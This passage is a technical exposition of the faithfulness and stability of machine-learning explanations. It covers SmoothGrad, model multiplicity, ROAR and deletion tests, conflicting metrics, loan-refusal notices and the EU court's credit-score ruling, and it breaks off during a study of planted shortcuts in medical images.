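‖∇*f*(*x*) − ∇*f*(*x*′)‖ ≤ *K* · ‖*x* − *x*′‖

In the example, the slope changes by 4, which is within the bound of 200 × 0.031 = 6.2. The gradients at two nearly identical inputs can differ greatly only if the network has high curvature.

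With more features, the output can even stay exactly the same. Suppose a model outputs *f*(*x*₁) + *x*₂. Raising *x*₁ from 0 to π/100, or about 0.0314, and lowering *x*₂ by the same amount leaves the output at 0, but the gradient changes from (3, 1) to (−1, 1). Dombrowski and colleagues proved a bound for this case. Scale the gradient to length 1 and call it *h*, and let *p* and *q* be two inputs with the same output. Under mild conditions,

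‖*h*(*p*) − *h*(*q*)‖ ≤ λ · *d*(*p*, *q*)

where λ is the largest curvature of the surface formed by all nearby inputs with that output, and *d* is the length of the shortest path along the surface. If the surface is strongly folded, this path can be much longer than the straight line between the two inputs, so images that look alike may still have very different gradients.

In a ReLU network, the gradient jumps at the edge of each linear region. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, observed this effect in an Inception network by gradually adding imperceptible random noise to a photo and plotting the gradient for one pixel. The gradient fluctuated strongly, although the network classified every image along the way correctly. A small change to an image therefore doesn't have to be specially chosen to alter the gradient a lot.

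### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad, the method that Smilkov and colleagues proposed, adds random noise to an image many times and averages the resulting gradient maps:

smoothed map = (1/*n*) Σ ∇*S*(*x* + ε), with a new ε drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ for each of *n* copies

For the wavy function, the average over infinitely many copies is 1 + 2 cos(100*x*) · exp(−(100σ)²/2), which gives:

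| Noise σ | Slope at *x* = 0 | Slope at *x* = 0.031 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.01 | 2.21 | −0.21 |
| 0.02 | 1.27 | 0.73 |
| 0.03 | 1.02 | 0.98 |

Once the noise is wide enough to cover a full wave, the two explanations nearly agree. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) gives a general bound on how fast a SmoothGrad map can change. The bound grows with the network's largest gradient, shrinks as the noise width σ increases, and does not depend on the number of pixels.

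Smilkov and colleagues found that a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values gave the clearest maps, though the best level varied from image to image. Using more than 50 copies made little visible difference, but 50 copies still take about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient. Some copies also have pixel values outside the valid range. For example, noise pushes a completely black pixel below black half the time. *AdaptGrad* (2024) identifies such copies as a source of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps.

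### Smoothing the network

Dombrowski and colleagues instead replace each ReLU with a smooth function, softplus:

softplus(*z*) = (1/β) · ln(1 + exp(β*z*))

A softplus with large β is almost a ReLU, and lowering β turns the corner at zero into a gentle bend. Between *z* = −0.1 and *z* = 0.1, a ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1, while the slope of a softplus with β = 1 rises only from 0.475 to 0.525. The bound on how much the gradient's direction can change is proportional to β, so a smaller β gives a stronger guarantee that the maps are stable. They keep the original network for the prediction and use the softplus version, with β around 1, only for the explanation.

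For a single ReLU unit, they proved that replacing ReLU with softplus is equivalent to averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input, with noise that closely resembles a normal distribution. The proof does not extend to deep networks, but the two methods produced similar maps there and made them about equally hard to manipulate. The softplus version needs only one forward and one backward pass. But at *z* = 0 a ReLU outputs 0 and a softplus with β = 1 outputs 0.69, and such differences can build up over many layers. Users should therefore check that the smoothed network still makes the same prediction.

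A developer can also train for low curvature from the start, by penalising rapid changes in the gradient or by using a smooth activation function during training. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, compared a network trained with ReLU to one trained with softplus on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. They measured how grainy the maps were by their average spatial frequency, which is higher for maps with more fine detail:

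| Map | Network trained with ReLU | Network trained with softplus |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0.202 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.196 |

The softplus network's plain gradients were smoother than the ReLU network's SmoothGrad maps, and they describe the network that makes the predictions. But this approach requires training a new network, so it can't explain one already in use. Softplus networks also usually learn more slowly. Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training at a fixed accuracy to make the comparison fair, so the experiment does not show how much accuracy a fully trained softplus network would lose.

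### What a smoothed map describes

The average of the gradients over noisy copies equals the gradient of the average output:

average of ∇*f*(*x* + ε) = ∇ [average of *f*(*x* + ε)]

A SmoothGrad map is therefore an estimate of the exact gradient of another function, the network's average output on noisy copies of the input. Whether it also describes the original network depends on how large a change the user has in mind. For the wavy function, starting from *x* = 0:

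| Increase in *x* | Actual change in output | Predicted by the plain slope | Predicted by the smoothed slope (σ = 0.03) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 1.5 | 0.51 |

The plain slope is accurate for the small step and badly wrong for the large one, while the reverse is true of the smoothed slope. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) makes a similar point with a function of one variable, where explanations fitted over different ranges differ on whether the score rises or falls. The smoothed slope is more useful to an applicant who wants to know what a meaningful rise in income would do, but a developer investigating why the network reacts to a tiny change needs the plain one.

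Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that noisy maps might be faithful, since the scattered pixels could be central to the network's decision. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola considered a similar case, a classifier that relies partly on background noise in some images but not in others. They thought an explanation meant for debugging should probably include the noise, while one meant for understanding what the classifier is modelling should leave it out and may need to be more stable than the classifier itself. That seems right as long as users know which kind of explanation they have, because a map without the noise would hide a fault that makes the classifier unreliable.

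Mehrpanah and colleagues tried to measure what smoothing loses. They define the "explanation gap" as the squared difference between the gradients of the original and the smoothed function, added up over the inputs. They use the change in average spatial frequency as a substitute, because most explanation methods never construct the smoothed function explicitly. For SmoothGrad on the ReLU network, this change is 0.390 − 0.286 = 0.104. The substitute measures how much detail a method removes, but it is weak because moving every highlight to another part of the image would leave it unchanged.

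Later tests confirm that smoothing improves stability but give no clear evidence that it improves faithfulness. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) applied 13 methods to eight image classifiers and measured how much each map changed when the image changed slightly. SmoothGrad's maps changed roughly a quarter to a half as much as plain gradient maps on every classifier. The plain gradient scored higher on six of the eight classifiers in a test of whether the highlighted pixels affect the output, but the test did not reliably separate the methods. Attention rollout, which traces how a transformer combines parts of an image, was the most stable method on the one network where it could be used, but its maps were nearly flat, so little in them could change.

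### Equally accurate models with different explanations

The random seed determines a network's initial weights and the order of its training examples, so two runs with different seeds on the same data produce different networks. Changing the architecture or the training settings can also produce models that perform equally well on test data. Researchers call the variation among such models multiplicity, and *The Curious Case of Arbitrariness in Machine Learning* (Ganesh, Taik and Farnadi, 2025) surveys the work on it.

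Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, studied how model indeterminacy affects explanations, using two credit datasets and one on car insurance. For each dataset, they trained 1,224 models, including logistic regressions and two kinds of neural network, and kept the best 3%. They also trained the best configuration 100 times, changing only the seed. They calculated SHAP values for 1,000 people and compared the five largest between every pair of models in each set.

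| Dataset | Models compared | Top five differ | A top-five feature changes sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Credit Card | Only the seed differs | 67% | 9% |
| | Best 3% | 90% | 55% |
| Give Me Some Credit | Only the seed differs | 47% | 10% |
| | Best 3% | 70% | 29% |
| Safe Driver | Only the seed differs | 61% | 0.6% |
| | Best 3% | 89% | 24% |

The third column may overstate the problem, since swapping the fifth and sixth features counts as a difference even if their values are almost equal. A change of sign is more serious, because an applicant's existing credit lines would then count against the application in one model's explanation and in its favor in an equally good model's.

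Models that made similar predictions did not necessarily have similar explanations. On two datasets, how much the models disagreed about a person's risk was practically uncorrelated with how much their explanations differed. On the third, explanations differed somewhat more when the predictions differed more. So a lender can't assume that an explanation is stable across models just because they give the applicant the same score.

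Correlated features make sign changes more likely. If two features almost always rise and fall together, a model that gives one a positive weight and the other a smaller negative weight can fit the data about as well as a model that gives both positive weights. Brunet and colleagues proved that in ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights, the range of nearly optimal weights widens as the correlation increases.

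### Unreliable explanations or different models

Brunet and colleagues' experiment suggests that these results arise because the models compute different things, rather than because SHAP is unreliable. They used the same random samples to explain every model, so two models with the same output for every input would have received identical explanations. The differences in the explanations therefore come from the models, and each explanation may be faithful to its own model.

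But the models may differ mainly on inputs that never occur. This version of SHAP also uses such inputs, and the training data does little to determine the models' outputs on them. If changing the feature to another realistic value raises the score in one model and lowers it in the other, the models do treat the applicant differently.

The second reading still leaves a problem for some users. A notice to a loan applicant can accurately report what the lender's model scored, but become useless as advice when the lender retrains the model a month later. Scientists are affected too. *But Are You Sure?* warns that when several models are nearly optimal, explaining one of them may reveal little about the process it models.

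One remedy is to average several models. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) reports that explanations of such ensembles agree with one another more than explanations of single models do. As with SmoothGrad, it matters which model makes the decisions. If the ensemble does, its explanation describes the right model, but if a single network does, the averaged explanation may hide what is peculiar to that network. It would also matter for a student network that is smoother than its teacher.

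### Disagreement between methods

Two methods can also give different explanations for the same prediction by the same model. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and financial companies in the United States. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. When comparing explanations, the data scientists mostly ignored the exact attribution values, which they did not consider comparable across methods, and looked at the top features, their order and their signs.

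Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures. Suppose one method ranks debt (+), income (−) and age (+) as the top three features, in that order, and another ranks debt (+), age (+) and income (+). The measures give:

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Features in both lists | 3/3 |
| Rank agreement | Features also in the same position | 1/3 |
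| Sign agreement | Features in both lists with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Features with the same position and sign | 1/3 |
| Rank correlation | Overall similarity of the two orders | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features in the same order | 2/3 |

One study compared six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, plain gradients, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. For a neural network trained on data about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the seven features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. On photos, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 on which large segments mattered, but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 across individual pixels.

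Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different quantities, not because one of them is wrong. On the tabular data, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. Slopes and slopes times inputs can rank features differently, as in the example of the two investments. Comparing the methods is useful only if the user first decides which quantity they want.

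*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree. Training could do this by making a model more nearly linear, which would make it easier to explain. But agreement alone is weak evidence of faithfulness, since several methods may share the same fault.

Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations, each pair for one prediction about a defendant, to find out how people choose when explanations conflict. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the time it was an option and gradient times input only 7%. In about a third of cases, they preferred a method for its theory or because it was newer, and in another third because its explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favors plausible explanations and may lead people to reject one that correctly shows that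 a model is strange or biased.

Fourteen participants said they encountered such disagreements in their own work. Half of them relied on personal rules of thumb, such as using a favourite method, and five had no clear way to decide. Only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful to the model.

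## Removing the top-ranked features: how faithfulness is measured

Most tests of faithfulness remove the features that an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the output changes. In a deletion test on a photo, a program removes the pixels in order of rank and records the score of the predicted class after each step. If the ranking is right, the score should fall quickly, so a small area under the score curve counts as good. An insertion test starts from an empty image and adds the top-ranked pixels first, so a large area counts as good.

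Suppose a classifier gives a photo divided into four patches a score of 0.9. Removing the patches one at a time, starting with the top-ranked, changes the score to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 under ranking A, and to 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 under ranking B. Including the original 0.9, the scores average 0.32 for A and 0.56 for B. A is more faithful by this measure because its average is lower.

The program must replace the missing pixels with something. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) follows the common practice of using zeros for deletion and a blurred copy of the photo for insertion. Either way, the classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on, and its score may fall because the image is damaged rather than because evidence is missing.

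This flaw matters more when developers build a method to do well on the test. Møller and colleagues train a second network to rank pixels so that the classifier's output changes as little as possible when only the top-ranked ones remain, which amounts to optimising the insertion curve directly. Their maps also do well on other measures and pass the test with randomised weights. But a network trained this way could learn to exploit the classifier's reactions to strange images, which would improve its insertion score. Kavak and Wachinger make a similar complaint about Diffusion Integrated Gradients, which steers its paths with a reward trained on its own test measure. The method kept 96% to 99% of its best score with the steering switched off, so the steering contributed little.

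### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of the fall comes from damage alone. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photos with a constant value and tested ResNet-50, a widely used classifier:

| Photos | Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Original | 76.68% |
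| 90% of pixels replaced | Original | 0.5% |
| 90% of pixels replaced | Retrained on such photos | 63.53% |

A random tenth of the pixels contains most of the information needed to classify the photos. The original network fails on images reduced this way mainly because it was not trained on them.

Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed a test called remove and retrain, or ROAR. It computes an attribution for every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. A larger drop in the new network's accuracy indicates a better attribution method. They removed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels and trained five networks each time. They used three datasets, ImageNet, Food 101 (photos of dishes) and Birdsnap (photos of birds).

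Plain gradients, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did worse than random removal on all three datasets and at every level of removal, and no better than an edge detector. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, did not beat random removal either, and was often worse than a single gradient map. Two variants, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random removal. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the attributions from each noisy copy before averaging them, and VarGrad takes the variance of the attributions across the copies.

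Some of the poor results may come from how the test ranks attributions. A pixel with a large negative attribution goes to the bottom of the list, although the network may depend on it heavily. Squaring the attributions moves such pixels to the top. When Hooker and colleagues did this for the three basic methods, all three did slightly better than random.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a separate run on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes. Retrained networks were as accurate as before when up to 70% of the pixels were removed based on rankings from Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation or DeepSHAP (a version of SHAP for neural networks). Removing the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest lowered accuracy.

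### What a retrained network can show

The attributions describe the original network, not the retrained one. Suppose every photo of a ship shows both a hull and water, and the original network uses only the hull. A faithful map highlights the hull, but a network retrained on photos without hulls can learn to recognise ships by the water. Its accuracy then stays high, so the faithful map gets a poor score.

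Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. They also expect accuracy to drop sharply once the last of a set of redundant features is removed, which is one reason to test several levels of removal.

They also checked the test on artificial data, where they had planted the informative features themselves. Each example has 16 features:

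*x* = *a* · *z*/10 + *d* · η + ε/10, with the label depending on whether *z* is positive

Here *z* and η are random numbers drawn anew for each example, ε is a little extra noise, and *a* and *d* are fixed lists of 16 numbers. Only the first four entries of *a* are nonzero, so only four features depend on *z*. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell, as it would have with a good ranking, but with retraining it held until they had removed 75% of the features and began removing the informative ones.

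They count this as a success for retraining, but the original model does use the 12 uninformative features. All 16 features contain the disturbance η, so the model can use the 12 to subtract η from the other four, much as a model may need a patient's age to correct a blood pressure reading. Once the 12 are removed, the original weights no longer cancel η, but a retrained model can cancel it by comparing the four informative features with one another. The fall without retraining therefore shows that the original model depends on the 12 features, while ROAR measures which features hold information about the label that the others cannot supply.

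*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) shows that a map can even do well on ROAR without containing any information about the model. Suppose an image has two pixels, each randomly 0 or 1, and the label equals the left pixel. A map that ranks the left pixel first for every model gets a perfect score, because removing that pixel removes all information about the label. If a model relies on the right pixel instead, a map that correctly ranks that pixel first gets a bad score.

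The same thing happens with real photos. When Song and colleagues blurred the heatmaps of several methods on three image datasets, the ROAR score improved in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring doesn't involve the model and so cannot add information about it. Another filter that makes maps coarser improved the score in 74. Some of the differences were small.

The shape of the removed area seems to be the reason. On photos of 200 bird species, Song and colleagues compared the removal of random scattered pixels with the removal of one random rectangle of the same total area:

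| Share removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, scattered pixels | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| Accuracy, one rectangle | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

A network can predict an isolated missing pixel from its neighbours, but not the middle of a large hole. Hooker and colleagues noticed that removing the pixels ranked highest by SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, so part of those methods' advantage may come from the shape of their maps. In the CIFAR-10 run, too, smoothing one method's maps was enough to make it perform as well as Grad-CAM.

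### Making absence familiar during training

Another way to avoid the problem of damaged inputs is to train the model on incomplete ones, so that the same network can make the predictions and be tested. In 2024, Andreas Madsen and colleagues added masked inputs to fine-tuning, the stage at which developers adapt a trained language model to a task. Madsen and colleagues later extended the idea to the main training of Steerling-8B. Anywhere from none to all of a training text was masked, so the model learned to handle texts missing a single word and texts with hardly any words left.

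They call an attribution faithful, with respect to a given set of changes to the model's input or internal variables, if it meets two conditions:

- **Agreement:** the attributions predict how much each change will alter the output, within a stated tolerance.
- **Validity:** the model's training covered inputs or internal states changed in this way.

A deletion test on an ordinary image classifier violates validity. ROAR satisfies it, but only for the new network.

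A valid attribution can still fail to predict the effect of removing several features together. Steerling-8B's attribution for a word is the drop in the output's logit when a mask replaces that word, so it exactly predicts the effect of masking that word alone. But if either of two words is enough to produce the output, both attributions are zero, and their sum wrongly predicts that masking both words would change nothing.

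Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. They work for Guide Labs, a company whose business is interpretable models, so they have a commercial interest in the claim that explaining ordinary models afterwards is unreliable. However, the ImageNet accuracies of 0.5% and 63.53% independently support the case for validity.

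### Three criteria and a spare feature

Even with a good way to represent absence, researchers must decide what to measure. Three widely used criteria differ on this. Infidelity applies to a list of attributions φ. It takes random changes *I* to the input, predicts the resulting fall in the score *s* from the attributions, and averages the squared error:

infidelity = average of (φ · *I* − [*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*)])²

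The other two apply to a rationale *R*, which is a set of features that an explanation names as important:

sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(input with only *R*)

comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(input without *R*)

A faithful explanation should have low sufficiency, despite the metric's name, because the features it names should be enough to keep the score up. It should also have high comprehensiveness, because the score should fall sharply without those features.

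Consider a model that outputs 1 if *x*₁ or *x*₂ is present and 0 otherwise, and an input with both:

| Features named | Output with only these | Output without these | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *x*₁ and *x*₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An explanation that names only *x*₁ gets the best possible score on sufficiency and the worst on comprehensiveness. Both scores are correct, because *x*₁ is enough to produce the output, but the model produces the same output without it. If the model required both features, the scores would be reversed.

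A rationale that names both features scores perfectly here, but in a longer input, a rationale that names every feature would also score perfectly while explaining nothing. Researchers therefore have to limit the length of a rationale, and the two criteria can then favour different rationales.

Infidelity depends on which changes the test makes to the input. If a test removes one feature at a time from the "or" model, the output never falls, and the attributions with the lowest infidelity are 0 and 0. If the test also removes both features together, as often as it removes each one alone, the attributions with the lowest infidelity are one third each. The Shapley values are one half each.

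### Measures that contradict one another

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) examined how consistent such measures are. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 and compared four kinds of heatmap with the output of an edge detector. Gradient times input ranked first in the deletion test when the average colour replaced the removed pixels, but DeepSHAP ranked first when random colours replaced them.

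They also ran the test in reverse, removing the lowest-ranked pixels first, so a good ranking should make the score fall slowly. In this version, the edge detector was among the best and gradient times input came last. The edge detector does well without using the network because it ranks flat areas of colour lowest, and replacing a piece of clear sky with the average colour removes little that the network needs.

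The two versions of the test also gave conflicting results for individual photos. For every method, photos whose heatmaps did well when the top pixels were removed first tended to do badly when the bottom pixels were removed first. This would happen if some photos easily lose their prediction whichever pixels are removed. The scores would then partly measure the photo instead of the heatmap.

Even with a single measure of faithfulness, the ranking of the methods varied from photo to photo. Tomsett and colleagues calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha never exceeded 0.48, and researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The method with the best average score may give a poor map for a particular patient's scan. The experiment covered only one small network, and Tomsett and colleagues present it as an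 illustration of what can go wrong, not as a general result.

Testing the measures on a model whose important features are known in advance would show which measure is right. Tomsett and colleagues tried this with images generated by known rules, but it worked only with very simple models, whose results did not resemble those of their main network. Hooker and colleagues' artificial data has a similar limitation. It also shows that planting informative features in the data does not determine which features a model will use.

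The criteria can also contradict each other without any noise or damage. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with a model that has four features, each present or absent. Its score is 20 with all four and 0 with none, and adding a feature never lowers it. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three explanations, using the two highest-ranked features of each as its rationale:

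| Attributions | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation scores best on one criterion, and any two criteria rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders. The attributions 12, 3, 2 and 1 exactly predict the effect of removing any single feature, but features 1 and 2 on their own produce a score of only 1.

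More precise measurement cannot resolve this, because the numbers are already exact. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that users must first decide what an explanation claims. They rewrite eight existing criteria in a common form to show the choices behind them: which altered inputs to compare, which responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine those responses. ROAR does not fit this form because it changes the model.

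### Reasons for a refused loan

Shanklin and colleagues argue that how an explanation will be used can settle some of these choices, and they test the idea on the notices that US lenders must send to rejected applicants. The official interpretation of the rules requires lenders to disclose every factor that was a principal reason for the rejection, but not to say how or why it counted against the applicant. It does not prescribe a single method for choosing the reasons. One of its example methods picks the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants at or slightly above the passing score. Another compares the applicant with the average of all applicants.

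Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method for machine-learning models in 2022, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. The method works as follows:

1. Group related features into factors that a notice can name, such as credit history.
2. Choose the profile of an approved applicant as the reference input.
3. Use Shapley values to divide the difference in the log-odds of default between the applicant and the reference among the factors.
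4. List the factors with the largest shares.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that, for notices of a fixed length, this method is equivalent to choosing the notice that does best on a particular test of faithfulness. The test resets various groups of factors to their reference values and measures the correlation between the fall in the log-odds and the share of the named factors reset. A lender that adopts the method therefore also adopts this test as its criterion for faithfulness, even if unintentionally.

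The choice of reference can change the main reason. Take the linear loan score from the beginning, with 4 points per year in the job, 0.5 per hundred dollars of monthly income and −6 per missed payment, and the applicant with 3 years, 4,000 dollars and 2 missed payments:

| Approved reference | Years in job | Income | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong: 10 years, 6,000 dollars, none missed | −28 | −10 | −12 |
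| Borderline: 4 years, 3,800 dollars, none missed | −4 | +1 | −12 |

The applicant's short time in the job seems to explain the refusal when the reference is the strong applicant, but the missed payments explain it when the reference is someone who only just passed. The Wells Fargo researchers allow several references, but use a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each feature in their illustration. Shanklin and colleagues prefer a reference near the threshold, because a notice should explain why the lender refused the loan instead of approving it, and show the applicant where the application fell short. This argument is convincing and agrees with one of the official examples.

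They find no such answer for factors that interact. In their example with credit history and credit use, Shapley values keep both factors off the notice, although correcting either would help most. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case but fail for the "or" model, where a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so both factors score zero.

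Grouping the factors differently would also change the notice. If the lender treated credit history and credit use as one factor, that factor would receive the whole joint effect of 4 and come first on the list. Shanklin and colleagues also leave open how to judge the model's responses and how to combine them.

### The European Court's ruling on credit scores

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain data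 about her equal weight. The information it sent her, which included a score, suggested her credit standing was very good.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the woman should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. To let her check this information, the expert also wanted the company to disclose a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule over the year around her assessment.

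The Court of Justice held that she has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The word "actually" makes this a requirement of faithfulness, and the Court also said that the company must account for any difference between the result it reported and the real one. The company must explain the system however complex it is, but a complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because the explanation must also be concise and intelligible.

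Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a national law cannot rule out access in every case that involves a trade secret. A company making this claim must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. This could make faithfulness easier to check, since a regulator with access to the scoring program can compare the explanation with what the program does.

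The judgment does not prescribe a method, but it suggests that a company could tell people how far different data would have changed the result. The company can find this out by running its program again with altered data, without any attributions or reference input, but it still has to choose the alterations carefully. If either of two bad entries is enough for a refusal, correcting only one changes nothing. An applicant who saw a list of single changes might then conclude that correcting these entries is pointless, when correcting both would reverse the decision.

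According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a revised EU directive on consumer credit gives borrowers, from 20 November 2026, a right to an explanation whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of their data. This right applies even if a person makes the final decision.

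## Finding hidden shortcuts in medical and other images

One main reason to explain a model is to find out whether it relies on the wrong features. A shortcut, or spurious signal, is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to what the model should recognise. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) lists as examples pen marks in photos of skin lesions and chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs. Doctors insert a drain to treat a collapsed lung, so a classifier that detects drains finds patients who already have a diagnosis and may miss undiagnosed ones.

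Researchers call this the Clever Hans phenomenon. As *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts, Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reacting to his questioners' facial expressions. He could not answer when he could not see their faces.

The snow in the husky experiment was easy to notice once LIME had highlighted it. A shortcut that nobody has thought of is harder to discover, and the images being examined may not contain it.

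### Models with planted shortcuts

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models with known shortcuts and checked whether explanations revealed them. They used photos of ten dog breeds, X-rays of knees with arthritis, and X-rays of children's hands, which the model sorted into five stages of bone development. In each dataset, they added a small hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of a single class. On the hand X-rays, for example, the tag "MGH" marked the pre-puberty class.

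They then measured, without relying on any explanation, whether the models had learned the shortcut. They took images that a model did not assign to the marked class, added the signal and counted how often the prediction switched to that class. They called a model spurious if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every signal and class.

They tested three kinds of explanation:

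- **Attributions:** plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation.
- **Concept activation (TCAV):** the user supplies example images of a concept, such as a tag. A linear classifier learns to separate them from other images inside the network, and TCAV measures how the class score responds to a change in that direction.
- **Influence functions:** these rank the training images by how much the loss on a test image would change if each of them counted for more in training.

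Influence functions are difficult to compute for a deep network, so Adebayo and colleagues computed them for a logistic regression trained to imitate the network. The two models' outputs had a correlation of 0.87. The rankings therefore describe the logistic regression, and they are evidence about the network only to the extent that both models rely on the same training images.

### Confirming a suspected shortcut

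For the attribution methods, the ideal map of a spurious model highlights only the planted signal. Adebayo and colleagues compared real maps with this ideal using SSIM, the measure of picture similarity from the randomisation tests. They treated values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. For the hand X-rays, the similarities were:

| Method | Tag, spurious model | Tag, normal model | Blur, spurious model |
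|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

All four methods highlight the tag when the model relies on it (first column), but they also highlight it, somewhat less strongly, when the model does not (second column). On the dog photos, the plain gradient map was even closer to the ideal for the normal model (0.76) than for the spurious model (0.71). A bright tag on the map is therefore not enough for a developer to conclude that the model uses it. Guided backpropagation had the highest scores in both columns, as expected of a method that partly redraws the edges of an image.

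None of the methods revealed the blur, even though Adebayo and colleagues knew where it was. A heatmap shows where the important pixels are but not which of their properties matters, and a blurred background covers much of the image.

TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them, but it missed the blur. It raised no false alarms for normal models. Influence functions put more images containing the signal near the top of their rankings for spurious models, but only if the test image also contained the signal.

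### Finding an unknown shortcut

A developer who does not suspect a tag may have no tagged images to examine. To simulate this, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of spurious and normal models on clean images. If the maps are alike, the developer cannot detect the shortcut from them. When the tag was the shortcut, the similarity on hand X-rays was 0.35 to 0.39 for three attribution methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. TCAV scores for the wrist, finger joints and other anatomical concepts did not differ significantly between the two models.

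Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not reveal unknown shortcuts. The TCAV result supports this fairly directly. The measure for attributions is harder to interpret, because a similarity of 0.35 means that the maps differ considerably, and the difference might come from the shortcut or just from the random seed. Comparing two normal models would help to separate these causes. In any case, a developer usually has no normal model to compare with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective for unknown shortcuts after all, and proposes a measure for comparing different kinds of explanation.

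The user study is more direct evidence. About half of its 200 participants had trained a machine-learning model before. They rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Adebayo and colleagues told one group that the model might rely on spurious signals and did not tell the other. The median ratings were:

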